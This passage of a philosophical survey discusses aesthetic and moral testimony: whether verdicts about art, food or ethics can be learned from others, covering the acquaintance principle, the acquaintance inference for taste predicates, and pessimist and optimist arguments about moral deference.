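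Sauchelli first replies that the principle concerns aesthetic properties, such as grace, and need not cover artistic ones, such as importance in the history of art. Anyone can learn from a book that *Fountain* is a seminal work, which no sensible version of the principle denies. In 1965, for example, the painter Roman Opalka began painting the whole numbers in order, starting with a white 1 at the top left of a black canvas. The first picture goes up to 35,327. A reader can grasp the plan from this description and may think it a profound way to treat time, but she cannot tell whether the canvas is beautiful to look at.

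Hanson anticipates the reply and says that many people accept the principle as a rule for art criticism in general. Sauchelli finds that version too implausible to be interesting. But when the editor calls *Citizen Kane* one of the greatest films ever made, he is surely praising its originality and intelligence as well as its look. If the principle covers only aesthetic properties and not artistic value, it is no longer clear that it forbids Evelyn to believe him.

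Sauchelli's other reply is that a reader may be acquainted with a conceptual work through a description of it. If the work is an idea, an accurate paraphrase can be a surrogate for it, much as an English translation of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice* can be for the German original. Hanson denies that such works are ideas, arguing that destroying the object seems to destroy the work and that a different object would have given the work a different value. Sauchelli answers that the original urinal is gone, yet Duchamp does not seem to have made a new work each time he replaced it. The idea may also include how the artist presents it, which would explain why the choice of object matters. Sauchelli claims only that Hanson has not ruled out the view that every conceptual work is an idea.

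The reply is persuasive for works whose value lies mainly in an idea. But it saves the principle by treating reading a description as acquaintance, so for these works the principle excludes only someone who has heard a bare verdict, such as "*Fountain* is brilliant", without learning what Duchamp did.

### Trivial or false

These concessions lead to a challenge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Livingston, that no version of the principle is both true and non-trivial. If the principle requires experience of the object itself, photographs are counterexamples. If it also allows experience of surrogates, its content depends on what counts as a surrogate. If anything that enables a person to judge properly counts, the principle is true but trivial, because it means only that to judge properly, a person needs whatever enables her to judge properly.

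Tooming's account comes close to this. He counts a way of engaging with a work as first-hand if the work's artist or tradition treats it as standard, and as a surrogate if they merely permit it. In 2021 the Italian artist Salvatore Garau sold an invisible sculpture for $18,000, saying that it existed only in his own and other people's imagination. On Tooming's account, imagining such a work might be the first-hand way to experience it. He agrees that this makes the notion of acquaintance somewhat trivial, but he welcomes the result because it directs attention to the differences between kinds of art.

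Livingston ends with the modest principle that some aesthetic judgements require direct experience because our powers of description are limited. According to *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts*, these judgements concern qualities based on perception and complex features of exceptional or unusual works. This principle is neither trivial nor obviously false, but it is narrower than Wollheim's, which was meant to cover all aesthetic judgements.

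Errol Lord's version better explains which judgements are special. He requires acquaintance with a highly specific aesthetic property rather than with the object that has it. Titian's *Diana and Callisto* is balanced, as are thousands of other paintings, but it is balanced in a particular way. A good photograph could acquaint someone with that particular balance. Sauchelli suggests that she could even get a fair sense of it from a companion painting, *Diana and Actaeon*, which has a similar composition. A friend's remark that *Diana and Callisto* is balanced would not acquaint her with that particular balance at all.

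Jon Robson objects that people can get some idea of the specific way in which a thing is beautiful without perceiving it. They learn something about the beauty of a piece of music, for example, just by finding out that it is a requiem and not a lullaby. Sauchelli replies that this is far too little to judge by, and that "requiem" would mean little to a person who had never experienced solemn music. Both replies are correct, but the second applies to few people. By Budd's reasoning about the green door, someone who has heard Verdi's *Requiem* understands solemnity well enough to believe a friend who calls another requiem solemn.

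The surviving version is therefore narrow. To judge the particular way in which a thing is beautiful, a person normally has to have experienced that way of being beautiful, in the thing itself or in something that shares it. The claim is not trivial, since a sufficiently good description might have made experience unnecessary. But it gives no reason to reject Evelyn's belief that *Citizen Kane* is great, because that belief does not specify a way of being great. Lord does not think his requirement limits which aesthetic judgements are permissible, whereas Hopkins's modified principle would. That principle remains consistent if enough exceptions count as lapses, but a pessimist still has to explain why it lapses for fjords and Mozart.

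### How rich a description must be

If a description can sometimes serve as a surrogate, what a person can learn about beauty from text depends on how much the description has to contain. Hopkins observes that no aesthetic property depends on every property of an object, so if two things share all the properties that matter to elegance and one is elegant, the other must be too. This suggests that a description settles a verdict only if everything that fits it would deserve the same verdict. "A moonlit harbour with two boats, painted in blues" fails this test because it fits both masterpieces and hotel-room decorations, and most image captions fail it too. The short description of *Fountain* comes much closer to passing, at least for the judgement that the work is witty.

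Passing the test is not enough, because the reader must also be able to use the description. A computer stores a photograph of the Taj Mahal as a list of numbers that fixes the colour of every point, but no human reader could tell from a printout of the list that the building was beautiful. A musical score is also marks on paper, but Lord holds that musicians can learn about a work's aesthetic features from it by imagining how the work sounds. Tooming extends this to anyone with a trained ear, a good auditory imagination and enough background knowledge. He leaves open whether the reader must imagine the timbre of the instruments as well as pitch and rhythm.

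Tooming also gives a reason to distrust imagination when the text is less detailed than a score. People control what they imagine, so an imagined object cannot surprise them as a real one can. A score limits this freedom by fixing the notes. A paragraph about a painting leaves the reader to supply most of the colours and shapes, so if she finds the result beautiful, she may be admiring mainly what she added.

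The case is less clear for a reader who could judge from a complete description without imagining anything. Sibley thought descriptions too general for this, but Hopkins points out that a writer could tailor the terms to the particular work. He accepts that a person with taste and enough knowledge of a thing's other properties should in principle be able to work out some of its aesthetic character. Under his modified principle, she still may not believe the result, because she has not grasped its truth in experience. Since the description is complete, a defender of this principle cannot justify it by saying that the text left out something relevant.

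## Saying a dish is delicious without having tasted it

A woman's friends tell her that the lobster rolls at a certain restaurant contain paprika and are delicious. She can simply tell a stranger that they contain paprika. But if she says "The lobster rolls are delicious, but I have never tried them", the stranger will probably be puzzled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from aesthetics, in which someone calls *Guernica* harrowing without having seen it. Pessimists often take the oddity of such remarks as a sign that the speaker should not have formed the belief. That does not follow, because people know many things they should not say, and the rule against such remarks may apply only to speaking.

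### How the implication behaves

When someone says "The lobster rolls are tasty", the hearer infers that the speaker has tried them. This is an acquaintance inference. In *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference* (2014), the philosopher Dilip Ninan set out the linguistic facts that an explanation of this inference has to fit, and compared it with two more familiar kinds of implication.

A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating, and the hearer infers it by assuming that she is trying to be helpful. A passer-by who tells a stranded motorist "There is a gas station around the corner" implies that it is open. He can cancel the implication by adding "but it isn't open", and there is no such implication if he says there isn't a gas station around the corner. Adding "but I haven't tried them" to "The lobster rolls are tasty" makes the remark odd without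 cancelling the suggestion that the speaker has tasted them. "The lobster rolls are not tasty" suggests this just as strongly.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. "John stopped smoking" and "John didn't stop smoking" both presuppose that he used to smoke, and nobody can sensibly add to the positive sentence that he never did. The acquaintance inference is similar in both respects. But "John probably stopped smoking" and "Did John stop smoking?" also presuppose that he used to smoke, whereas a person who says that the lobster rolls are probably tasty, or asks whether they are, does not suggest that she has eaten one. A speaker can also reject a presupposition by saying "John didn't stop smoking, he's never smoked in his life!", but "The rolls aren't tasty, I haven't even tasted them!" makes no sense.

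Ninan (2020), in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, points out that the implication also disappears under "must" and "might". Someone who finds an empty plate can say "The carrot cake must have been delicious" without having tasted it. Sometimes the implication is about another person. A man asked about Sue's holiday in Sardinia may reply that the seafood is delicious although he has never been there. He is speaking for Sue and implies that she has eaten it.

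The evidence consists mainly of invented sentences and linguists' own judgments of how they sound. Ninan notes that speakers seem to vary in how easily the implication disappears. The broad pattern is clear enough to support a theory, but a theory that depended on one subtle example would be less secure.

### Whether the speaker lacks knowledge

Ninan first explained the pattern by assuming that people should assert only what they know, and that in general a person can know whether a dish is tasty only if she has tasted it. The second assumption is a version of Wollheim's Acquaintance Principle for food. If the woman says the rolls are delicious, a hearer who expects her to assert only what she knows will infer that she knows they are delicious, and therefore that she has eaten one. The same reasoning applies if she says they are not tasty, but not if she says they are probably tasty, since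 a person may know that much from hearsay. On this account, "The rolls are delicious, but I haven't tried them" is odd for the same reason as "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining".

If this is right, the woman does not know that the rolls are delicious, and the unavailability pessimist has some support from ordinary speech. Ninan admitted that he had not explained why knowledge of taste should require tasting, and he has since rejected the account. *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* (Ninan 2024) considers a party guest who has eaten one of two similar desserts. The guest says that either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious, but that he could not tell them apart. We infer that he has tasted at least one of them. The original explanation does not account for this inference, because its principle covers only knowledge about a single dish. It would not help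 to add that nobody knows an either-or statement about taste without knowing one of its halves, because this guest knows the whole statement and neither half. Ninan accepts that such cases show only that the explanation is incomplete.

Another of Ninan's examples seems more damaging. A person who says that the soup tastes like it contains saffron also implies that she has tasted it, though she is not praising or criticising it. Ninan uses this to show that the implication extends beyond evaluations, but the example also bears on knowledge. Suppose a waiter with a heavy cold learns from the chef that the soup tastes of saffron. If a customer asks, he will say "I'm told it tastes of saffron", since leaving out "I'm told" would suggest that he had tried it. But he seems to know what the soup tastes of, since he could properly warn a customer who dislikes saffron. So a speaker can know something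 and still be unable to say it without giving the wrong impression, and the woman with the lobster rolls may be in the same position.

### Explanations that concern only speech

Jon Robson explains the oddity as a misleading implicature about the source of the speaker's judgement. On his view, people who call things beautiful also advertise their own perceptiveness and intelligence, so someone who repeats a friend's verdict implies that she has abilities she has not shown. She may still know that the thing is beautiful. This explanation has some trouble with cancellation, though. A person who says that Jill has four cars can add that she doesn't mean only four. If "I haven't seen it" merely cancelled a claim to good taste, a speaker should be able to add it to "The painting is beautiful" just as easily. Robson could reply that it is strange to boast and then immediately withdraw the boast.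 But that would not explain the case of the waiter, who isn't trying to be seen as a judge of soup.

Jennifer Lackey thinks the problem is a general one about second-hand assertions. Lackey argues that when someone knows something only because another person told her, and knows nothing else relevant about it, she sometimes should not assert it, even though she still knows it and there is nothing wrong with her believing it. For example, a cancer specialist should not give a patient a diagnosis based only on a colleague's word, because the patient is entitled to expect a specialist who can explain it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics dispute Lackey's non-aesthetic examples, and the account requires changes to some leading theories of assertion. It also makes the wrong prediction for well-informed speakers. Someone who has read twenty detailed reviews of a comedy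 knows plenty of other relevant things about it, yet if she says it is hilarious, people will assume that she has seen it.

According to a third group of theories, calling a thing delicious or beautiful expresses a feeling. Nils Franzén defends this view of aesthetic assertions, and Ninan now defends a similar view about taste. Ninan thinks the norms of assertion allow a person to call a dish delicious only if she likes its taste, which she cannot do without having tasted it.

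To extend this to longer sentences, Ninan starts with a record of what a person has tasted. Each dish she liked gets a 1, each dish she didn't like gets a 0, and each dish she hasn't tried stays blank. If *n* dishes are blank, there are 2ⁿ ways to complete the record. She may assert a sentence only if she believes it and it is true however the blanks are filled in.

Suppose a speaker liked the crème caramel, disliked the sponge cake and has not tried the apple tart, and that nothing else is on the table. Her record has a 1 for the crème caramel and a 0 for the sponge cake, and it can be completed with either number for the tart. She cannot assert "The apple tart is delicious", which is false if the tart gets a 0, or "The apple tart is not delicious", which is false if it gets a 1. She can assert "Either the tart is delicious or it isn't", because it is true either way. She cannot say "Exactly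 one thing on the table is delicious", because a 1 for the tart would make it two. This explains why that sentence implies that the speaker has tried everything. Words such as "might" and "believe" need separate rules, because they remove the requirement to have tasted the dish.

Ninan's rule restricts what she may assert, not what is true, so she can still believe that the tart is delicious. He points out that someone may believe this of a dessert because it looks good and everyone at the party is raving about it. "I believe the crème caramel is delicious, but I haven't tried it yet" sounds normal. The theory allows such a belief to be knowledge. It needs widening to cover the soup, since a person can say that the soup tastes of saffron without liking or disliking it. On the wider theory, she would be expressing how it tasted to her. Franzén concedes that his account fits poorly with other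 parts of contemporary expressivism.

Some linguists think the requirement that the speaker has tried the dish is part of the sentence's meaning. In *Acquaintance content and obviation*, Anand and Korotkova treat it as a presupposition that words like "must" can remove, an idea Ninan develops in a 2020 paper. On a standard view, a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false, so the woman who had not tried the rolls would have said nothing true, and nothing she could know. According to *The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification* (2022), the sentence entails that the speaker has tried the dish, so what she said would be false. Ninan objects that, on the presupposition theory, a person could believe that the crème caramel is delicious without believing what "The crème caramel is delicious" states. The same objection seems to apply to the entailment theory. Even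 if one of these theories were correct, the woman could know what her friends know about the rolls, and would only lack a simple sentence for it.

Only Ninan's original explanation offers much support for pessimism, and he has given it up. The others place the fault in the remark or its wording, so a pessimist who still thinks something is wrong with the belief needs another reason.

### Norms about what to believe

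Unusability pessimists think the restriction covers belief as well as speech. Hopkins calls the relevant rules norms of use. They determine whether a person may form a belief on some subject, but not whether the belief would count as knowledge.

Hopkins leaves open which norm applies. One candidate is the Acquaintance Principle, understood as a norm of use. Another, which he calls the Requirement, is that a person has a right to an aesthetic belief only if she grasps "the aesthetic grounds for it". Evelyn, who believed an editor's bare word that *Citizen Kane* is great, breaks both. If she watched the film and still could not see what was great about it, she would satisfy the Acquaintance Principle in its simple form but not the Requirement. A person who could grasp a work's merits from a thorough description would satisfy the Requirement without seeing the work, although defenders of the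 Requirement usually assume that this cannot happen.

The most common objection is that beliefs are subject only to epistemic norms, which concern truth, evidence and knowledge. Suppose a man promises his wife not to think about work on holiday, then reads an email and comes to believe that his firm has lost a contract. He may have broken his promise, but his belief is not defective. Many philosophers hold that a state governed by any other kind of norm would not be a belief at all. Hopkins replies with familiar cases in which people seem to accept other norms, such as a chemist who will not adopt a colleague's answer until she has worked through the problem herself. Rachel McKinnon and others have questioned whether these norms are really non-epistemic.

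A pessimist can instead deny that aesthetic judgements are beliefs. Hills has considered a similar move for morality, proposing a state she calls a "ulief", which understanding governs as knowledge governs belief. If judging a film great were a ulief, Evelyn would have no right to it, because she doesn't understand why the film is great. But she could still have an ordinary belief that it is great, based on the editor's word. The optimist was defending that belief, so this pessimist avoids the objection by no longer disagreeing with the optimist.

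Hills also applies the idea of understanding to art. In her view, aesthetic understanding means grasping the reasons a work has or lacks a certain value, and aesthetic virtue requires it. This seems right about virtue, since we would not call someone a fine judge of films just because he had memorised a critic's ratings. But an optimist can say that Evelyn's belief is modest and that she still has a lot to learn about film. A belief can be permissible without displaying a virtue, so Hills needs a further argument to show that Evelyn should have no opinion until she understands.

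Nguyen's autonomy argument gives a reason to want to make up one's own mind. On this view, relying on someone else's judgment is like a runner taking a taxi to the finish line. If the activity of judging matters more than being right, Evelyn may well learn something by believing the editor, but she misses the point of watching films.

The comparison works only if accepting a verdict ends the activity. A taxi ride replaces the run, but Evelyn can believe the editor and still spend an evening, or several, trying to see what he sees. She might even watch more patiently because she trusts him. Robson and Wallbank, in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also ask which value the argument depends on. Nguyen seems at times to care about autonomy for its own sake, and at other times because it prolongs our engagement with a work. If engagement is what matters, deferring is bad only when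 it cuts engagement short. Nguyen could reply that a viewer who already has the verdict looks for confirmation and lets someone else direct her attention. That risk is real, but it is a reason to be careful about when one reads reviews, and it applies equally to being told that a film is probably great.

Other pessimists worry about how deferring affects the person, rather than about any single judgement. Jerrold Levinson and Nick Riggle think that someone who gives up cherished judgements because a critic disagrees may lose part of her aesthetic personality. Errol Lord and Madeleine Ransom think that deferring can stunt a person's taste, much as a calculator can stop a child from learning arithmetic. But tastes change all the time, and few people want to keep their childhood tastes. Lord and Ransom also allow that beginners may need to defer to get started. These are good reasons not to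 defer constantly, but they don't show that Evelyn was wrong to accept one verdict about a film she had not seen.

### Buying tickets and choosing schools

Keren Gorodeisky points out that we sometimes spend a good deal of time and money on works that friends or critics have praised, which would be hard to explain unless we were at least close to knowing that the works were good. She takes this to support unusability pessimism, the view that testimony can supply such knowledge but we may not adopt the verdict as our own. An optimist could use the same observation and drop the restriction on adopting the verdict.

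The fact that people buy film tickets on a friend's word shows less than either side needs. Suppose Evelyn would consider a great film worth €40 and a dull one worth nothing. It then makes sense for her to buy a €12 ticket if she thinks the film has more than a 30 per cent chance of being great. Spending more would require more confidence, but still not knowledge. Friends also usually give reasons for their recommendations, so someone who buys a ticket on a friend's word is rarely relying on testimony alone.

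*The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* (Nguyen 2017) gives more revealing examples. In one, a father hears nothing worthwhile in rap, but his child wants to study it. Roger, a professor of music theory whose ear the father trusts, tells him that rap is a complex and musically valuable form, and the father pays for lessons. He wants his child to learn something of real musical value, so he isn't simply predicting that the child will be happy. He also lets Roger's word override his own experience, which creates a difficulty for Hopkins. Hopkins explains film recommendations by saying that the norm lapses when we have to choose and have nothing of our own to go on, but the father has his own experience of listening to many albums.

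Aesthetic education depends on this kind of trust. A student spends an hour looking at a painting because his teacher thinks it worth an hour. If she says that next week's class will cover the most profound paintings of the twentieth century, he may reasonably believe her and decide to attend. Yet Nguyen thinks something would be wrong if he simply copied her verdicts. So people rely on testimony to decide what to study and whom to learn from, but are reluctant to rely on it for their own aesthetic judgments.

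This is not just a division between acting and believing, as Nguyen shows with a pair of cases. A rich man sees no beauty in a Turner painting, even after long study, and has given up hope of seeing any. Experts assure him that it is a masterpiece, so he hangs it in his bedroom for the rest of his life because he is confident that it makes the room more beautiful. This seems ridiculous. But if he ran a small museum and hung the same painting there for the same reason, it would seem quite sensible. The experts are equally reliable in both cases, so Meskin's explanation, that good informants are scarce, does not account for the difference. Nor does Robson's, since the man would be showing off more in the museum than in the bedroom. (Robson could fairly reply that he was explaining assertions and not interior decoration.)

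Nguyen proposes that two properties are at issue. Following John McDowell, he compares beauty with being frightening. A grizzly bear merits fear and a caterpillar does not, whether or not a particular person is afraid of either. Similarly, a painting may merit being found beautiful even if the person looking at it is unmoved. On Nguyen's account, testimony can establish that the painting merits this response, but a person can know that it is beautiful, without qualification, only if she has had the response herself. The museum director needs to know only that a painting merits the response, whereas a person chooses a painting for his bedroom because he finds it beautiful.

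The bedroom case has a simpler explanation, close to one that Nguyen credits to Malcolm Budd. Imagine a woman born without a sense of smell who keeps lilies by her bed solely because people say they smell lovely. She is behaving oddly, but surely she knows that they do. The flowers are no use to her there, though they would be useful in a hospital ward, where others could smell them. Likewise, the rich man may know that his Turner is beautiful and be foolish only in where he hangs it. Nguyen resists this explanation because he finds it strange for someone to say he knows from Jane that an album is beautiful when he has tried for years to hear its beauty and failed. He admits that the intuition is delicate and that many readers may not share it.

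### Testing for unusable knowledge

Nguyen's sentence about Jane's album could help distinguish unusable knowledge from no knowledge, since it concerns knowing and not just asserting. But the speaker has listened for years and heard nothing beautiful, which might itself make him doubt Jane. A better test would be "I know from Jane that the album is beautiful, but I haven't heard it yet". If people found that as odd as a flat "The album is beautiful" from someone who had not heard it, that would support the unavailability pessimist. If they accepted it, the problem would seem to be with asserting the verdict. The waiter's soup would be a useful control, because few people deny that testimony about saffron can give knowledge.

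It would also help to ask two separate questions about Evelyn, who believes the editor's correct claim that *Citizen Kane* is great: does she know that it is great, and should she have formed the belief? An optimist expects people to answer yes to both, an unavailability pessimist expects them to answer no to both, and an unusability pessimist expects them to say that she knows but should not have formed the belief. Researchers would have to ask the same questions about a train time, because people who are wary of testimony in general might answer no to both there too.

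The editor's reliability can also be varied. Daniel Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, recommends changing one detail of a case at a time. He uses this method against the claim that a bare verdict gives no reason to admire a work, which Whiting's argument for unavailability relies on. Kiara, a reliable judge, tells someone that the song "Azz Everywhere" is beautiful. Wodak thinks the hearer then has more reason to approve of the song than if Kiara had said only that it was a song, or if a less reliable judge had called it beautiful. So her word must give him some reason to approve. If that is right, Harry had some reason to admire the Rembrandt he had only heard about, and Whiting can no longer infer from the lack of any such reason that Harry's belief was irrational.

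The method does not work for every response. If Banzai laughs because someone tells him that a joke was funny, he does not seem to have any more reason to laugh than Ed, who hears only that someone said something. Wodak accepts this but thinks approval is different. A follower of Whiting could argue that admiring a painting is more like laughing at a joke than like approval. Even then, Banzai could still know that the joke was funny, and he might reasonably ask to hear it.

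## Being told that eating meat is wrong

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently noticed that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she talks to a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She knows this friend is normally trustworthy and reliable, so she believes it. Hills introduced the example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), where she argues that adults have strong reasons to think about moral questions for themselves and that refusing to do so is "unacceptable".

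Evelyn, who took an editor's word about *Citizen Kane*, could have watched the film. Eleanor needs no comparable experience to think through whether eating meat is wrong, so a pessimist about moral testimony cannot easily object that she lacks one. Pessimists have proposed several other things that she might lack.

### What Eleanor takes on trust

Nobody would object to Eleanor trusting her friend's answer about how farmers keep pigs. She could also have asked for advice, which Hills distinguishes from testimony in a passage that *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes and criticises. On Hills's account, someone who takes advice subjects it to "critical scrutiny" and uses it to guide her own thinking, while someone who trusts testimony does not try to gather the reasons. Hills would not object if the friend had said that meat farming causes too much suffering and Eleanor had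 weighed this for herself.

Even a bare moral verdict can convey factual information. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling*, imagines a hearer who already thinks that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain when caught. He knows that his friend agrees, and that she is an expert on which animals feel pain. When she says that eating fish is wrong, he infers that fish feel pain and draws the moral conclusion himself. Fletcher reads an example by Philip Nickel the same way. In it, a man cannot decide whether to lend rent money to a friend who is addicted to heroin, and his mother tells him to wait until the friend gets his life together. Following her advice seems harmless, because mother and son presumably share values, and he mainly learns from her that the money would help the friend avoid facing his addiction.

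The dispute is therefore about hearers who already have the facts. Sarah McGrath describes someone who knows everything relevant about the death penalty that the speaker knows, has no reason to think her own judgement is impaired, and either thinks the death penalty is permissible or is undecided. This person then decides that it is impermissible solely because the speaker says so. Eleanor, like Melanie, is a clear example only if her friend knows no relevant fact that she doesn't.

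### Understanding why it is wrong

Hills thinks that Eleanor may well come to know that eating meat is wrong, but that she does not understand why it is wrong. Some pessimists think that Eleanor gains no knowledge, because nobody can understand a moral claim without access to the reasons for it. Hills replies that a person can understand the sentence "that remark was unkind" without knowing why it is true, and that moral claims are no different from others in this respect.

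Hills defines this understanding by a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because raising animals for food makes them suffer greatly. To understand why it is wrong, Eleanor must believe that it is wrong and that the suffering is the reason. In suitable circumstances she must also be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
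3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar practice, such as buying eggs from caged hens, from the facts about the hens;
5. give the right explanation when she has only the verdict that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right explanation when she has only the verdict that buying the eggs is wrong.

Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps a person judge new cases correctly, and it gives her actions moral worth, which an action has when someone does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is not responding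 to what makes the action right, so Hills denies that it has moral worth. She calls a virtuous person "her own moral compass", a phrase quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*.

The problem with this argument is that Eleanor can believe her friend now and work out the reasons later. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, accepts that bare testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that she would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Sliwa adds that testimony often helps people to understand, as lectures and textbooks do in physics. A friend who says that an action is wrong because it is cruel also explains why it is wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also argues that testimony can give moral understanding when speaker and hearer cooperate.

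Hills could answer, correctly, that repeating "because it is cruel" is a long way from having the six abilities. But this only shows that Eleanor still has work to do, and believing her friend does not prevent her from doing it. Hills's own conclusion in her 2013 survey is fairly mild. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one would do better not to start. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgements, and others would do better to find a good adviser and do as he says. Trusting testimony is then "typically less than morally ideal", which most optimists could accept.

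The claim about moral worth is also open to dispute. Julia Markovits compares acting on moral testimony to taking medicine on a doctor's advice. The patient knows nothing about how the medicine works, yet the doctor's word gives him a good reason to take it, and he seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this leaves out the difference between the doctor, who responds to evidence about the medicine, and the patient, who responds only to the doctor.

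Sliwa argues that even if acting on testimony lacks full moral worth, the testimony is not the reason. In one example, Sam sees a child drowning, but going in would ruin his expensive new suit. He cannot decide what to do, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Perhaps Sam deserves less credit than someone who dived straight in. But he would not have deserved more if he had relied on his own judgement, which he had reason to doubt. Sliwa compares him to a poor swimmer who asks a friend to make the rescue, and thinks it strange to worry about whether the poor swimmer gets full credit.

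Another objection, from Fileva, is that people often rely on moral intuitions they cannot explain. Most people think that one may divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, but not push a man into its path to save the five. Philosophers have struggled for decades to explain the difference, and few people think it improper to hold both verdicts in the meantime. If Eleanor had simply felt that eating meat was wrong, without being able to say why, hardly anyone would have found her belief odd. So the oddity of believing her friend cannot come just from her failure to understand. Hills could reply that unexplained intuitions also fall short of the ideal, but she would then need a further reason for treating testimony as worse.

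### Character and feeling

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), Robert Howell imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers any moral question its user types. He is happy to rely on Google Maps to find a sandwich in New York, and he accepts that a person can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone else's word. On his account, which Hills summarises, the problem with doing so is the effect on her character. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another. Someone who gives money to the needy only because another person told her to may lack the feelings that would have led her to see for herself that she should. She may know that she ought to give but not want to, and her new belief may be unconnected to the rest of her moral outlook.

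Hills replies that these defects can occur without testimony. A man might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable, although this has nothing to do with his other moral views, or see that he ought to help the needy but not care much. And testimony doesn't always produce them. The belief that one should help the needy might fit very well with everything else the hearer thinks, and a true belief is a reasonable place to start if she wants to become better. Howell's account does explain why we might think less of an adult who needed an app to tell him not to torture cats, but in that example his character was bad before he opened the app.

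Fletcher also thinks feelings are the problem, but he is less concerned with virtue. He imagines a man on holiday who asks his friend Ruth for directions to a boxing match. When she says the stadium is on 21st Street, he believes her. When she adds that it is morally wrong to watch boxing, he believes that too and goes back to his hotel. Fletcher thinks the second belief seems strange as a state of mind, whatever its effect on the man's understanding or conduct. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, and we would expect someone who said it seriously to hold the view only half-heartedly.

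His explanation is that moral judgements are closely connected to feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment, which are hard to acquire just from being told that something is wrong. People feel anger in response to particular features of what someone has done, and feel that the action deserves it. They also have much less control over their anger than over their beliefs. If Ruth says only that her cousin did something immoral, her hearer has nothing in particular to be angry about. If the hearer has long thought capital punishment acceptable and now accepts her word that it is wrong, he will probably still feel no indignation about executions.

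On some theories, moral judgements consist wholly or partly of such feelings, so testimony alone can hardly produce a moral judgement. Fletcher thinks a moral realist, someone who believes there are moral facts, can use the explanation too. If believing that an act is wrong means believing that it deserves resentment, a hearer can get that belief from testimony, and it may even be knowledge. But he will then believe he should feel resentment that he does not feel.

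Fletcher is right about something in how such beliefs feel, but it is less clear that this is a reason against having them. As he acknowledges, people can have the same conflict when an argument convinces them that eating meat is wrong but they cannot blame anyone who eats it. Fileva gives the example of a person who judges a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without being upset. Nobody says that this person should withdraw the judgement until they feel upset. If a mismatch between belief and feeling is acceptable when the belief comes from an argument, then Eleanor's belief must be objectionable for some other reason.

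### Making up one's own mind

Perhaps the fault is that Eleanor has let someone else decide for her. Julia Driver discusses the idea that deference threatens autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. A natural reply, which Fileva takes from other philosophers, is that Eleanor still exercises autonomy when she chooses whom to trust. A pessimist could insist that she must reach the verdict itself by her own reasoning, but he would then have to explain why she need not do so in medicine or geography. Sliwa imagines a woman called Maria who has so little confidence in herself that she leaves every moral decision to her husband. Maria's autonomy has suffered, but it would have suffered just as much if she had let him decide what she wore and ate.

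Andreas Mogensen suggests that moral beliefs taken from others are not authentically one's own. Fileva replies that authenticity matters only once more important moral demands have been met. If Eleanor would reach the truth more often by deferring, it seems self-indulgent to prefer a mistake because it is her own, especially when other people or animals will suffer for it. She might reasonably insist on authenticity in her taste in music, where a mistake does others little harm.

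McGrath raises a different worry, that clear evidence of unusually good moral judgement is hard to find. We can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains. To check whether someone is good at answering difficult moral questions, we have to answer them ourselves, using the same kind of moral reasoning that we wanted help with. If McGrath is right, Eleanor may have a friend who knows about the ethics of eating meat and still have little reason to believe that the friend does.

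This would explain some caution about moral advisers. But, as Hills and Sliwa point out, it applies equally to Eleanor's own judgement, just as the similar worry about critics applied to Evelyn's own verdicts. Sliwa adds that we also use our own eyes to decide whether other people see well, and our own mathematics to decide whether they calculate well, yet we don't refuse to trust what they see or calculate. Eleanor needs only someone who is likely to be right about this question, perhaps because he has thought about it carefully and has given sensible answers to related ones.

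McGrath thinks the oddity of moral deference also raises a problem for moral realism. As *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the puzzle, nobody is surprised when Luc believes a geography expert who tells him that Tartu is in Estonia. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, John should likewise be able to learn that eating meat is permissible from a moral expert. A realist who thinks he can't has to explain the difference. Realists have the most to gain if the optimists are right that moral deference poses no special problem.

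### Everyday moral advice

Sliwa argues that moral deference seems strange mainly because philosophers choose strange examples. In one of her more ordinary examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than Sara's. They know his parents would be happy to pay, but they are still unsure, and they have an obvious interest in thinking it fair. In another, Susan cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl in her class or bullying her, and suspects that she is making excuses for them. In both cases they ask a friend whose judgement they trust and take her advice, which seems entirely sensible.

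Sliwa's other reason, besides bias, to prefer another person's judgement is that people differ in how well they recognise moral features of a situation. Anna, for example, does not want to send rude emails but often cannot tell when she has written one, so she asks a friend with a better ear for tone. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where doctors learn with practice which white patches are signs of disease. People may similarly learn to recognise unfairness or racism through experience, and some have more experience than others. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to notice it. Jones thinks that when the women he knows call another man sexist, he should believe them even if he cannot see why.

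Hills might call these cases of advice, but Sliwa doubts that people must always scrutinise advice before accepting it. Tom and Sara consulted their friend because they did not trust their own reasoning. If they reconsider after she says no, they may talk themselves into asking for the money anyway.

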